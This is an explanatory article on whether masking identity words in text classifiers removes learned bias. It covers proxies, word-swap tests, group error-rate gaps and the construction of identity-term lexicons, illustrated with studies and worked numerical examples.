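# Fairness through unawareness in text models: does withholding identity words remove learned bias, and what does it cost in accuracy?

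## What it means to withhold identity from a text model

Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a model treats groups fairly if it never explicitly uses protected attributes. These are characteristics, such as sex, race, religion or sexual orientation, on which law or policy restricts discrimination. In a table of loan applications, this means deleting the "sex" column. The equivalent in text is withholding identity terms, which are words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "she" that name or directly signal a protected attribute. An engineer can delete such a word, mask it (replace it with a neutral placeholder), or try to remove the concept from the model's internal numerical representation of the text.

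People usually withhold identity from a text model because the model has learned a bias from its training data. How this happens is easiest to see in a classifier that sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic.

### How a text classifier learns bias

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative, angry or sad, toxic or harmless. To build one, developers collect example texts, have people label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Most developers now start with a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict missing or following words across a huge body of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on the smaller labelled set. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was a common starting point for several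 years. Fine-tuning is optional with large language models. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often turn such a model into a classifier using only a prompt.

Training doesn't specify which words should matter, so the model can learn any pattern that lowers its error on the examples, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the meaning of the label.

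Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one such pattern to word frequencies in the training data. They trained a convolutional neural network, a design older than BERT, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which human raters had labelled as toxic or not. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual", and 0.3% and 0.06% for "queer". Among other identity terms, "feminist" was equally common in toxic comments and in all comments, and "atheist" very nearly so.

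In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had about the same share, roughly 9.6% × (3 / 0.5), or 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that treated the word alone as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than wrong. Only harmless comments containing the word could weaken that association during training, and by these figures the training data had fewer than 300 of them.

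Learned bias here means that the model's output depends on group identity because of patterns in its training data. It can arise without prejudiced raters. Even if all 127,820 labels had been correct, the model would still have learned the wrong association for the word.

Dixon and colleagues kept the identity terms and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed ones, on the assumption that encyclopedia text is harmless (raters confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000). For each term, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share into line with the dataset as a whole. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. They then tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into fixed templates. The spread in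 false positive rates between terms fell by 29%. In a control model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead, the spread grew slightly, so the improvement did not come from the extra volume of text. On ordinary comments, the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, barely changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

Most of the spread remained, but the reduction came with almost no loss of accuracy and without removing any words from the classifier's input. This result is a baseline for any method that does remove words.

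### The definition and its origin

Withholding addresses the same problem by removing the identity word associated with the skewed counts, while leaving the counts themselves unchanged.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) states the criterion in words that later authors repeat almost exactly. Let A stand for a person's protected attributes, X for everything else on record about that person, Y for the outcome of interest and Ŷ for the model's prediction of Y. An algorithm is fair under this definition if it does not explicitly use A in reaching its decision. Any rule of the form Ŷ = f(X) qualifies. The definition restricts only the inputs to a prediction, so an algorithm can meet it and still give two groups very different predictions.

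Two versions of fairness through unawareness are in use for language models. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) writes the condition as M(X; θ) = M(X∖A; θ), where M is the model, θ its weights, X the text and X∖A the same text without the reference to a social group, so removing the reference must leave the output unchanged. *LangFair* (2025), a software package for bias testing, checks only the input, and a use case fails if its prompts mention a protected group. If a prompt contains the word "gay" but the model's output would be the same without it, the model satisfies the survey's equation and the use case fails LangFair's check. Removing every mention from the input satisfies both versions automatically, whatever the model does with the rest of the text, so passing is weak evidence that the bias is gone.

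Before the name "fairness through unawareness" existed, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) discussed the idea as "fairness through blindness" in an appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness* that catalogues ways of discriminating. They rejected it because of "redundant encodings", other data from which one can work out the missing attribute. They argued that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile would almost certainly fail to hide that a user is gay, and cited an informal study that had predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends.

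Their alternative asks for more knowledge. Somebody, perhaps a regulator, has to supply a measure d(x, y) of how far apart two people x and y are for the task at hand. The classifier M assigns each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and the rule is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. In words, people who are alike for the purposes of the task must face nearly the same odds. The "awareness" of the title is awareness of this measure. It may well need group information, since equal test scores need not mean equal ability if one group had worse schooling. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying access to such a measure was among the hardest parts of their proposal, which helps to explain why the cruder idea survived.

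The contrasting phrase, "fairness through unawareness", was in circulation by October 2016. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) put it in quotation marks, described the idea as naïve and dismissed it within two sentences, again because of redundant encodings. Kusner and colleagues formally defined it the following year as a baseline, which they then criticised. In much of the technical literature, researchers use the name for a position they do not hold.

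### Why people reach for it

The idea is much better regarded outside that literature. Blind marking of exams and anonymous review of papers rest on the same principle, that a reader who does not know the writer's name cannot act on a prejudice about it.

Public opinion leans the same way, at least at first. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 American crowd workers in 2016 which facts a court may fairly use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The number of prior offences was acceptable to 95%, but gender to only 26% and race to 21%. Acceptance rose to 55% for gender and 42% for race when the question included the assumption that the attribute would make the estimate more accurate. The sample was small and not representative of the country, but the shift suggests that many people object to using these attributes by default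 and can be swayed by evidence about the consequences.

American statutes prohibit discrimination on protected attributes in housing, credit and employment (Teodorescu, *Protected Attributes and 'Fairness through Unawareness'*). *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) connects unawareness with the ban on "disparate treatment", which covers intentional discrimination and decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute. A company that withholds the attribute from its model can respond to a complaint by saying that the model never received it. Anthis and colleagues cite Goldman Sachs as an example of unawareness in practice. When married couples noticed in 2019 that the Apple Card offered wives far lower credit limits than their husbands, the bank replied that gender played no part in its decisions, which addressed the inputs to those decisions but not the difference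 in limits.

### The proxy objection

A proxy is information that correlates with a protected attribute without naming it. A postcode in a table can be a proxy, and so can a topic or turn of phrase in a text. A made-up example, small enough to check by hand, shows the problem proxies cause.

Suppose an employer has records on 500 men and 500 women, all equally qualified. Out of prejudice, it hired 40% of the men but only 20% of the women. The records also show whether each applicant plays netball, which 80% of the women and 10% of the men do. Netball never influenced a hiring decision. A data scientist then deletes the column for sex and trains a model on the remaining data.

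| | Women | Men | Hired in the past | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays netball | 400 | 50 | 80 + 20 = 100 of 450 | 22% |
| Does not play | 100 | 450 | 20 + 180 = 200 of 550 | 36% |

The model has no column for sex, but it gives netball players lower scores because, in the records, they were hired less often. The average score is 25% for women and 35% for men, so deleting the column has halved the original gap of 20 points. A cut-off makes the disparity larger. If the employer shortlists everyone with a score above 30%, the list includes 90% of the men and 20% of the women. With the column still in place, it would have included every man and no women, so deletion did help. Deletion also shifts some of the harm of the old prejudice from women who do not play netball to the 50 men who do.

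Withholding race can create unfairness even when, unlike in the previous example, there is no past injustice for a proxy to carry forward. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, it overcharges that group. Adding race to a linear model removes the overcharge, because the model can then separate the preference for red that comes from aggression from the preference that comes from group taste.

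These two cases lead to opposite conclusions because the attribute had a different role in each model before removal. It transmitted a prejudice at the netball-playing employer, whereas at the insurer it corrected the reading of another variable.

### Evidence from tabular data

In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, a demonstration for the Gradient Institute, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a hiring process in which the gender feature mainly serves to correct the model's predictions. About a third of the synthetic applicants were women, and the only recorded features were experience and gender. A logistic regression with both features predicted past hiring decisions with 77% accuracy, and women made up 27% of the applicants it selected. Without the gender feature, accuracy fell to 74% and the share of women among those selected fell to 17%.

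This happened because suitable women in the simulated data had, on average, less experience than suitable men. The full model had given maleness a negative weight, which in effect discounted men's longer experience. Without gender, the model weighed experience the same way for everyone and passed over suitable women in favour of less suitable men. Experience was also a moderately good proxy for gender, which a basic classifier could predict from it with 66% weighted accuracy.

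The composition of the selected group is more telling than the accuracy figures, which tend to get more attention than they deserve. The simulated company had hired only about 20% of applicants, so a rule that rejected everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. That is higher than the 77%, if that figure is the share of correct predictions. Because the data were simulated, the result shows that deletion can backfire, but not how often it does.

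Real records show a milder form of the same pattern. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students from their entrance-test scores and earlier grades. Dropping race and sex raised the prediction error slightly, from 0.873 to 0.894. They then used a causal model of how race affects test scores to simulate the same students with a different race. The unaware model's predictions still shifted, though less than the full model's. If the causal model is right, dropping race and sex reduced the bias but did not remove it.

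The best tabular evidence on how often unawareness helps is *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021). Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani expected unawareness to do poorly but included it because policymakers and students kept proposing it to them. In each of four settings, a model selected a fixed number of cases for help or inspection. The researchers measured fairness as the gap between groups in recall, the share of cases truly needing attention that the model found. Before any intervention, the disparities ranged from 30% to 100%.

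| Setting | Attribute removed | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to former jail inmates, Kansas | Race | Somewhat wider on average |
| Housing safety inspections, San José | Median income | No change |
| Pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | Age relative to grade | Somewhat narrower, with a moderate loss of precision |
| School projects at risk of going unfunded, United States | Poverty level | Somewhat narrower |

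This helped in two settings, hurt in one and made no difference in the fourth, and it did not close the gap in either setting where it helped. The null result in San José is plausible because the model there used 1,657 features, including census data and house prices, and a column for median income adds little to a model that already has house prices. Setting a separate score cut-off for each group closed the gaps in all four settings without appreciable loss of accuracy, but it requires knowing who belongs to which group.

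Four settings are too few to estimate how often deletion works, and comparing them does not show why race mattered differently in Kansas than poverty did in the school projects. They are enough, though, to show that deletion is not a safe default. More thorough removal can also fail. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), Parikh, Petersen and colleagues found that removing group information from a model's internal representations can widen the gaps in error rates. The review *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reaches a conclusion close to the one from 2011, that unawareness reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient because of proxies. However, *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) notes studies in which a blind approach worked for particular tasks. This fits the netball case, where the attribute conveyed little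 besides prejudice.

### Why text is harder

In all of these experiments, withholding identity was as simple as deleting a column, and the only dispute was over the consequences. A comment or a job application letter has no such column, so with text it is also unclear whether identity has been withheld.

Identity terms are the easiest part of identity to withhold, but even removing them requires a list. Dixon and colleagues compiled 51 terms by hand for their measurements and described the dependence on such a list as a weakness to overcome. A list of identity terms also misses personal names, which are not protected attributes but often reveal gender or ethnicity, as well as topics and references that make sense only when read together. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), which describes a method for rewriting sentences without their identity references,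 reports that longer or more complex texts often need several edits to remove all the references, some of which are implicit.

Each edit can also damage the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice, having grown up in Portugal, has an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" makes the sentence pointless, since the reader can no longer infer that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that thorough removal might require new vocabulary in Spanish or German, where nouns have gender.

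Text can also reveal the identity of both the person it describes and the person who wrote it. Masking "gay" in a comment about a neighbour hides the neighbour's sexual orientation, but no list of identity terms can remove the signs of the author's identity in the writing style. Anthis and colleagues mention that first-person pronouns are more common among people of lower social status, and that large language models readily predict the age, location and gender of Reddit users from their posts.

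Anthis and colleagues conclude from this that unawareness is impossible by design for large language models. The argument is strong for a general-purpose model, whose developer would have to remove every sensitive attribute from a vast and largely undocumented training corpus. It is weaker for a single-task classifier, whose developer chooses the fine-tuning data and the input and can at least remove the listed words from both. But that developer doesn't control pretraining. If "gay" is masked in a comment, the model's weights still reflect the words that usually appear near it, and many of those words are still in the rest of the sentence.

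## Measuring the bias before and after

Whether masking words like "gay" or "she" in a classifier's input makes it less biased depends on how bias is measured. A tester can change an identity term and see whether the output changes, compare error rates between groups of people, or list the words that influence the classifier's decisions. Masking guarantees a perfect result on some of these measures, even if the classifier still treats groups unequally.

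### The word-swap test

A word-swap test compares a model's outputs on two texts that differ only in an identity term or name. If f(x) is the score, from 0 to 1, that a classifier gives to text x, and x′ is the same text after the swap, the difference is

Δ = f(x) − f(x′).

The average of Δ over many pairs shows whether the model consistently favours one side. Positive and negative differences can cancel out, so testers also need the average of |Δ|, which shows how far the score moves regardless of direction.

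In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) defined a criterion called counterfactual token fairness. (A token is a word or part of a word, as the model reads it.) The tester lists identity terms and swaps them in each text to make every possible version. The criterion uses the absolute difference between the model's score for the original text, f(x), and its score for a swapped version, f(x′). The model passes if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text and every version, where ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. To measure how large the differences are, they also average |f(x) − f(x′)| over each text's versions and then over all the texts. Their baseline toxicity model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, a difference of 0.96 from changing one word.

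The swap test needs only texts and a list of terms. It doesn't require labels, information about who wrote the texts or access to the model's internals. Benatallah, Gaci and colleagues (2024) could therefore include three commercial sentiment models in *Empirical evaluation of social bias in text classification system*, alongside 11 classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

A good toxicity model should sometimes give different scores to two comments that differ only in an identity word. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online, unlike "That's so straight." Garg and colleagues expected few such pairs among comments that raters had judged harmless, because swapping the identity word in a harmless comment usually leaves it harmless. They therefore reported results for harmless and toxic comments separately and relied mainly on the harmless ones.

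The test also covers only differences that swapping a word can create. A single swap can't turn "Christians go to church" into its natural counterpart, "Jews go to temple". Dialect is even harder to test because there is no single word to replace. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, had to compare whole texts to study bias linked to dialect and text complexity.

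### What 219 systems did with 8,640 sentences

The best-known swap test for sentiment is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) presented in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. Its 8,640 English sentences come from 11 templates. Seven combine a person with an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw my mom in the market". The person is one of 40 first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans, or one of 20 phrases in matched pairs, such as "my son" and "my daughter". Each emotional template takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The 60 names and phrases therefore produce 1,200 sentences from each emotional template and 60 from each neutral one.

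Kiritchenko and Mohammad added these sentences as a second test set in a competition on measuring emotion in tweets. Fifty teams entered 219 systems. Each system predicted either the intensity of one emotion or the valence (how positive the writer's state of mind was) on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams knew about the second test set but not its purpose. The entries predate BERT, and many used support vector machines or LSTMs, an older type of neural network.

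For gender, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system. For race, they compared 144 pairs, each made up of the average score for the 20 African American names and the average for the 20 European American names. They counted a system as biased if a paired t-test found a consistent difference, using a strict threshold because they ran 438 tests.

| Predicted quantity | No consistent gender difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | No consistent race difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
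|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

By the column totals, 167 systems (76%) consistently scored one gender higher, and 186 (85%) consistently scored one race higher. In most systems, an African American name raised the predicted anger, fear and sadness and lowered the predicted joy and valence.

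In the systems with a consistent bias, the average difference was small, at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. The largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether a consistent 3% difference matters in practice. It would hardly show in a chart of average customer mood, but it could change the label of a text that scores close to a cut-off.

The systems without a consistent gender bias often changed their scores more when the gender changed. On anger, their scores moved by about 0.04, roughly twice as much as in the systems that consistently favoured women. These changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so the t-test did not detect a bias. A tester who looked only at the average of Δ would have ranked some of the most erratic systems among the fairest. Most of the systems without a consistent bias also did poorly on the real tweets.

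One simple system in the study learned only from the individual words in the competition's labelled tweets. Its scores for the two sets of names differed by less than 0.002, leaning slightly in the opposite direction from most entries. Many teams had also used pretrained word representations and emotion dictionaries, which are the more likely source of the race pattern, although the study did not isolate the cause. If they were the source, masking names in the labelled tweets would have left most of the problem in place.

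### The trouble with templates

Short artificial sentences allow clean comparisons, but they can be unlike anything in a model's training data. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found a result that the templates themselves may have produced. They inserted racial labels into three sets of sentences, including job descriptions of the form "A White cartoonist is a person who...". They then measured how often each model classified a positive or neutral sentence as negative, and subtracted the average rate across all racial groups.

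The researchers fine-tuned ten models for sentiment, ranging from small BERT-style models to Llama 3 and Mistral. Most of them made this error unusually often on one of the sentence sets when the text said "White". All ten were also less likely to call "White" sentences positive by mistake. Six models that were prompted instead of fine-tuned, including Gemma and Qwen 2.5, showed a similar but noisier pattern for both "White" and African American text.

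Their explanation is markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is White, so the model may be responding to how unusual the phrase "a White president" is. They found similar irregularities for default groups in gender and sexuality, which supports this explanation. Testing it properly would require pretraining a model on text that labels every group equally often, which they left to future work.

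Markedness can't fully explain the bias in every task. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an experiment that changed only names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models still rated women and people of colour above White men, though the word "White" never appeared in the documents. But hiring is a different task from sentiment analysis, and the same preference may not appear there.

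Even if markedness explains the sentiment results, the word "White" still changed the models' output. This fails a test of unawareness because the models used an identity term, but it is not evidence that they would treat White writers or customers badly.

One partial remedy is to include a version with no group label. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) compares the emotions that models assign to captions about a woman, a man and a person of unstated gender. Another partial remedy is to use more natural sentences. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a sentence about a member of one group and then rewrite it for another, for example by changing a leader's "his followers" to "her followers". This gives more variety than 11 templates, but somebody has to check that the rewrite changed only the group.

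### How current language models score

Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, repeated the Equity Evaluation Corpus test on four small language models, asking each to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. All four gave slightly higher ratings for women than for men. The race results no longer pointed one way:

- Mistral 7B rated emotions higher for European American names.
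- Phi-3.5 rated all four emotions slightly higher for African American names.
- A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rated African American names higher on anger and fear but lower on joy and sadness.

The fourth model, TinyLlama, ranked as most biased on this corpus and on every other benchmark in the study. On several of the others, over 90% of its replies did not follow the instructions, so its ranking may reflect its ability more than its bias. Yang (2025), in the thesis *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?*, argues more generally that a single fairness score mixes distinct kinds of failure.

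Results for larger models also depend on what is measured. In the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), Claude 4 did well on sentiment neutrality and poorly on stereotypical associations. Chatbot testers can also apply the swap to a user's request and measure the tone of the reply. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) did this with career-advice requests to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, comparing the sentiment, politeness and hedging of the answers. Neither model refused anybody, so counting only refusals would have shown no difference.

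Two swap tests from late 2026 cover newer models, but on related tasks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gave four small open models the same patient cases under 16 names that signalled race and sex. Across the names, the average pain rating ranged from 7.03 to 7.13 for Qwen 3, 7.67 to 7.83 for Gemma 3 and 7.43 to 7.67 for Ministral 3. Llama 3.2 averaged 7.33 for every name, which would happen if it gave each of the six cases a fixed whole-number rating, whatever the name. Whole-number ratings can be too coarse to show a small effect of the name.

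Explicit group labels had a clearer effect in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), which asked six models to estimate how widespread various stereotypes are. All six gave higher estimates for stereotypes about the target groups than for stereotypes about control groups. The average difference ranged from 0.84 for MiMo-V2.5 to 2.08 for Qwen3.7-Max, and the effects were medium or large by the usual statistical standard. Some of this difference may be accurate because stereotypes about some groups are more common, which is another instance of the asymmetry problem.

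These results suggest that a name alone now has little effect on some small open models, while explicit group labels can still shift a model's output. They don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 score on sentiment.

### Gaps between groups

A group gap compares how a classifier performs on texts from different groups, with no swapping. The groups can consist of the people who wrote the texts or of those whom the texts describe. Let A be the group, Y the correct label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and Ŷ the classifier's label. Three rates are in common use:

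- share of positive predictions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g)
- true positive rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g)
- false positive rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g)

The gap is one group's rate minus the other's. With more than two groups, a tester can subtract the average rate instead, as Kohankhaki and colleagues did.

Comparing the share of positive predictions between groups requires knowing only which group each text belongs to, but it counts real differences in opinion as bias. If women liked a hotel more than men did, even a perfectly accurate classifier would show a gap. A balanced test set, in which group and correct label are uncorrelated, avoids this.

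The true and false positive rates require correct labels as well as group membership, so they take more work to measure. If the raters who supplied the labels were prejudiced, their prejudiced labels count as correct. Each rate also covers only the texts with one of the two correct labels, so testers should report both. Equalized odds, a criterion from the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, requires both rates to be equal across groups.

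None of the three rates shows what causes a gap. The cause could be an identity term, a proxy or a dialect that the classifier handles poorly. Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, describe another possible cause, the tendency of language models to associate an ordinary word or situation with a particular emotion. If one group uses such a word more often, its texts get skewed scores, and swapping identity terms will not reveal this.

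Garg and colleagues showed that a classifier can pass a group-gap test and fail a swap test, or the reverse. Suppose "gay" and "straight" appear in entirely different kinds of sentence. A classifier could label every real sentence correctly, and so have no group gap, yet fail on the swapped versions, which never occur in the data. A classifier that ignores both words would pass the swap test, but it would have a group gap if it were accurate only on the kind of sentence in which "straight" appears. Experiments with CausaLM, a method for estimating a concept's effect on a classifier, showed that swap effects and group gaps can also differ in practice.

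### Counting identity terms among the influential words

The count of influential identity terms comes closest to the definition of unawareness, because it asks directly which words the classifier uses. Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made it the fairness measure in *NLPGuard*, a framework for reducing a classifier's reliance on protected attributes. They first ran a method called integrated gradients, which divides each prediction among the words of the text. If aᵢ(w) is the contribution of word w at its i-th occurrence and n is the number of occurrences, the word's importance is

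I(w) = (a₁(w) + ... + aₙ(w)) / n.

One measure of bias is the share of the K most important words that refer to a protected attribute, with importance calculated by integrated gradients. This measure needs no labels or knowledge of who wrote the texts, but integrated gradients requires access to the model's weights.

GPT-3.5 judged that 93 of the 400 most influential words (23%) for a widely used BERT toxicity classifier referred to protected attributes. The count depended heavily on how the words were labelled. Crowd workers found 108 (27%), and two experts on the team found 72 and 66. A ready-made dictionary of 51 identity terms matched only 9, so by that measure the classifier was almost unaware of protected attributes. The choice of explanation method also mattered, since a second method agreed on only 307 of the 400 words.

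Sentiment classifiers may rely less on such words. In a BERT model that Greco and colleagues trained on tweets and Reddit comments about the 2019 Indian election, 16 of the 200 most influential negative words were protected, as were 11 of the 200 most influential positive ones. The team deleted these words from the training texts of the corresponding class and retrained the model. The new lists again contained 16 and 11 protected words, but only two in each had been there before. Checking only the original words would have missed the replacements and suggested near-total success.

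The measure averages over occurrences, which gives a rare word as much weight as a pronoun that appears in half the texts, so the count does not show how many people are affected. It also ignores context, so it treats "black" as a protected word even in "a new black desk".

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels hotel reviews as positive or negative. The test set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews by women, and the same numbers by men. For simplicity, every review opens with "As a woman" or "As a man".

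The classifier first scores the wording of the opinion. Clear praise scores 0.90, faint praise 0.60 and a plain complaint 0.30. Sarcastic complaints ("Lovely, another cold shower") also score 0.60, because the classifier takes them literally. Each group wrote 60 reviews with clear praise, 40 with faint praise, 80 with plain complaints and 20 with sarcastic complaints.

The words "woman" and "hairdryer" then each lower the score by 0.12, because both appeared mostly in complaints in the training data. In the test set, "hairdryer" appears in 75% of the women's reviews and 10% of the men's, which makes it a proxy for gender. It appears in praise as often as in complaints, so it does not indicate the reviewer's opinion. The classifier labels a review positive if its final score is 0.50 or more.

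A single deduction changes the result only for reviews with faint praise, which start at 0.60 and drop to 0.48, below the cut-off. Before masking, every woman's review has at least one deduction, so the classifier misses all 40 of the women's reviews with faint praise. It misses only four of the men's, the ones that mention a hairdryer. Masking replaces "woman" and "man" with "person", a word that has no effect on the score, so the ten of the women's 40 reviews that do not mention a hairdryer now count as positive.

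| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Average word-swap difference, \|Δ\| | 0.12 | 0 |
| Reviews whose label changes after a swap | 69 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| True positive rate, women and men | 60% and 96% (gap 36 points) | 70% and 96% (gap 26 points) |
| False positive rate, women and men | 0% and 18% (gap 18 points) | 5% and 18% (gap 13 points) |
| Share of positive predictions, women and men | 30% and 57% (gap 27 points) | 37.5% and 57% (gap 19.5 points) |
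| Identity terms among the ten most influential words | 1 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the other eight influential words, besides "woman" and "hairdryer", express opinions.

The zeros in the right-hand column would appear for any classifier. Since x and x′ differ only in the masked word, they become the same text after masking and must get the same score. Masking doesn't guarantee that the group gaps will also be zero. They shrank by about a quarter to a third, and "hairdryer" accounts for all of the remaining gap.

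A test set of this size is large enough to detect the remaining gap in true positive rates. With 100 positive reviews per group, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Detecting a three-point gap would take roughly a thousand positive reviews per group.

A small change to the example makes masking harmful. Suppose "woman" raises the score by 0.12 instead of lowering it, which offsets the deduction for "hairdryer". The true positive rate is then 100% for women and 96% for men. The average |Δ| is still 0.12, because an absolute difference is the same whether a word adds to a disadvantage or corrects it. Masking again brings this average to zero, but it now widens the gap in true positive rates from 4 points in women's favour to 26 points against them.

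### Which measures can judge unawareness

A word-swap test can be used to evaluate unawareness as long as the model still receives the identity terms. Before any masking, the test shows whether the terms affect the model's output. It is also useful if a developer removes the terms only from the training texts, because they will still appear in new texts and the model may have learned associations with them in pretraining.

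Once the developer masks the input as well, the test can only find gaps in the word list, so the tester has to swap terms that the list might have missed. Garg and colleagues did something similar when they kept 12 single-word terms out of training and tested on those, along with three two-word phrases. The count of influential words has the same limitation, although a labeller that applies the identity categories broadly may also catch some proxies. In the study by Greco and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 labelled "headscarf" as a reference to religion.

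Neither measure can show whether unawareness has made the classifier fairer. Showing that requires measuring the gaps between groups on natural texts, before and after masking, with the same balanced test set. If a gap persists, a team can train a probe, a separate classifier that guesses the group from the masked text, to check whether the remaining words still reveal it. Both checks require a group label for each test text, so a team that withholds identity from its model still has to collect it for testing.

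## Choosing the words and removing them

Anyone who withholds identity terms has to decide which words to remove, what to replace them with, and whether to edit the training texts, the new texts the classifier will label, or both. Researchers have made these choices differently, which explains much of their disagreement about whether removal works.

### Finding the words

The simplest way to choose identity words is to use a fixed list. Many researchers have reused the roughly 50 terms that Dixon and colleagues compiled by hand. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of the filters that decide which web text enters a model's training data, still used list matching, finding mentions of gender and nationality by comparing sentences with entries in Wikidata, a public database. In a separate step for names, software identified the people named in each text and looked up their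 gender and country of birth in Wikidata. This works for well-known people, such as heads of state, but misses private individuals who have no entry.

Software can also expand a short list. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, started with ten pairs of terms, such as "man" and "woman". They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each pair, they found the ten words closest to each term and matched every word in one set with every word in the other. They kept a match only if its two words shared enough of their 500 nearest neighbours. An earlier attempt to complete analogies ("man is to woman as X is to...") failed whenever X was a generic word such as "person", for which it could produce "each", "whether"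 and "every". The neighbour method works better, but it still finds words used in similar contexts, which are not always identity terms, so a person has to check the results.

In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) built a much larger lexicon of 15,123 terms covering religion, race and nationality, and sexual orientation and gender. They collected terms from sources such as United Nations population tables and the glossaries of LGBTQ organisations. Linguists and software then added grammatical variants, common misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". The lexicon also records whether a term has a meaning unrelated to identity and whether each sense is neutral or pejorative.

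This extra information is meant to help software distinguish "black" the colour from "black" the group. The accompanying tool uses grammar to keep "black" when it describes a person, as in "a black teacher", and ignore it when it describes a desk. Klu and Sethi tested the tool on online comments that people had already labelled for identity. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that are found. Plain matching against the full lexicon scored about 91%. The grammatical filter lowered the score because it also discarded genuine mentions, and a recognition model trained for the task reached only 92%. Klu and Sethi concluded that plain matching was the most practical choice.

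Plain matching makes even more sense for withholding, because missing an identity word is worse than masking a word unnecessarily. Missing "black" when it describes a person leaves their race in the text, whereas masking it when it describes a desk rarely matters. The lexicon does not cover words that only suggest a group, such as "temple" or "kinky hair".

Greco and colleagues' NLPGuard selects words using the classifier instead of a dictionary. It ranks words by their influence on the classifier's predictions, and then a person or a language model picks out those that refer to a protected attribute. To decide how far down the ranking to go, Greco and colleagues removed the top words from the test texts in steps of 50 and measured how much the toxicity classifier's F1 score fell. After about 400 words, further removal made less difference.

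They gave GPT-3.5 the nine protected categories in Britain's Equality Act 2010 and asked it to assign each word to one of them or to none. Its labels agreed with those of two experts at 0.67 and 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Crowd workers agreed with the experts at 0.48 and 0.44, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

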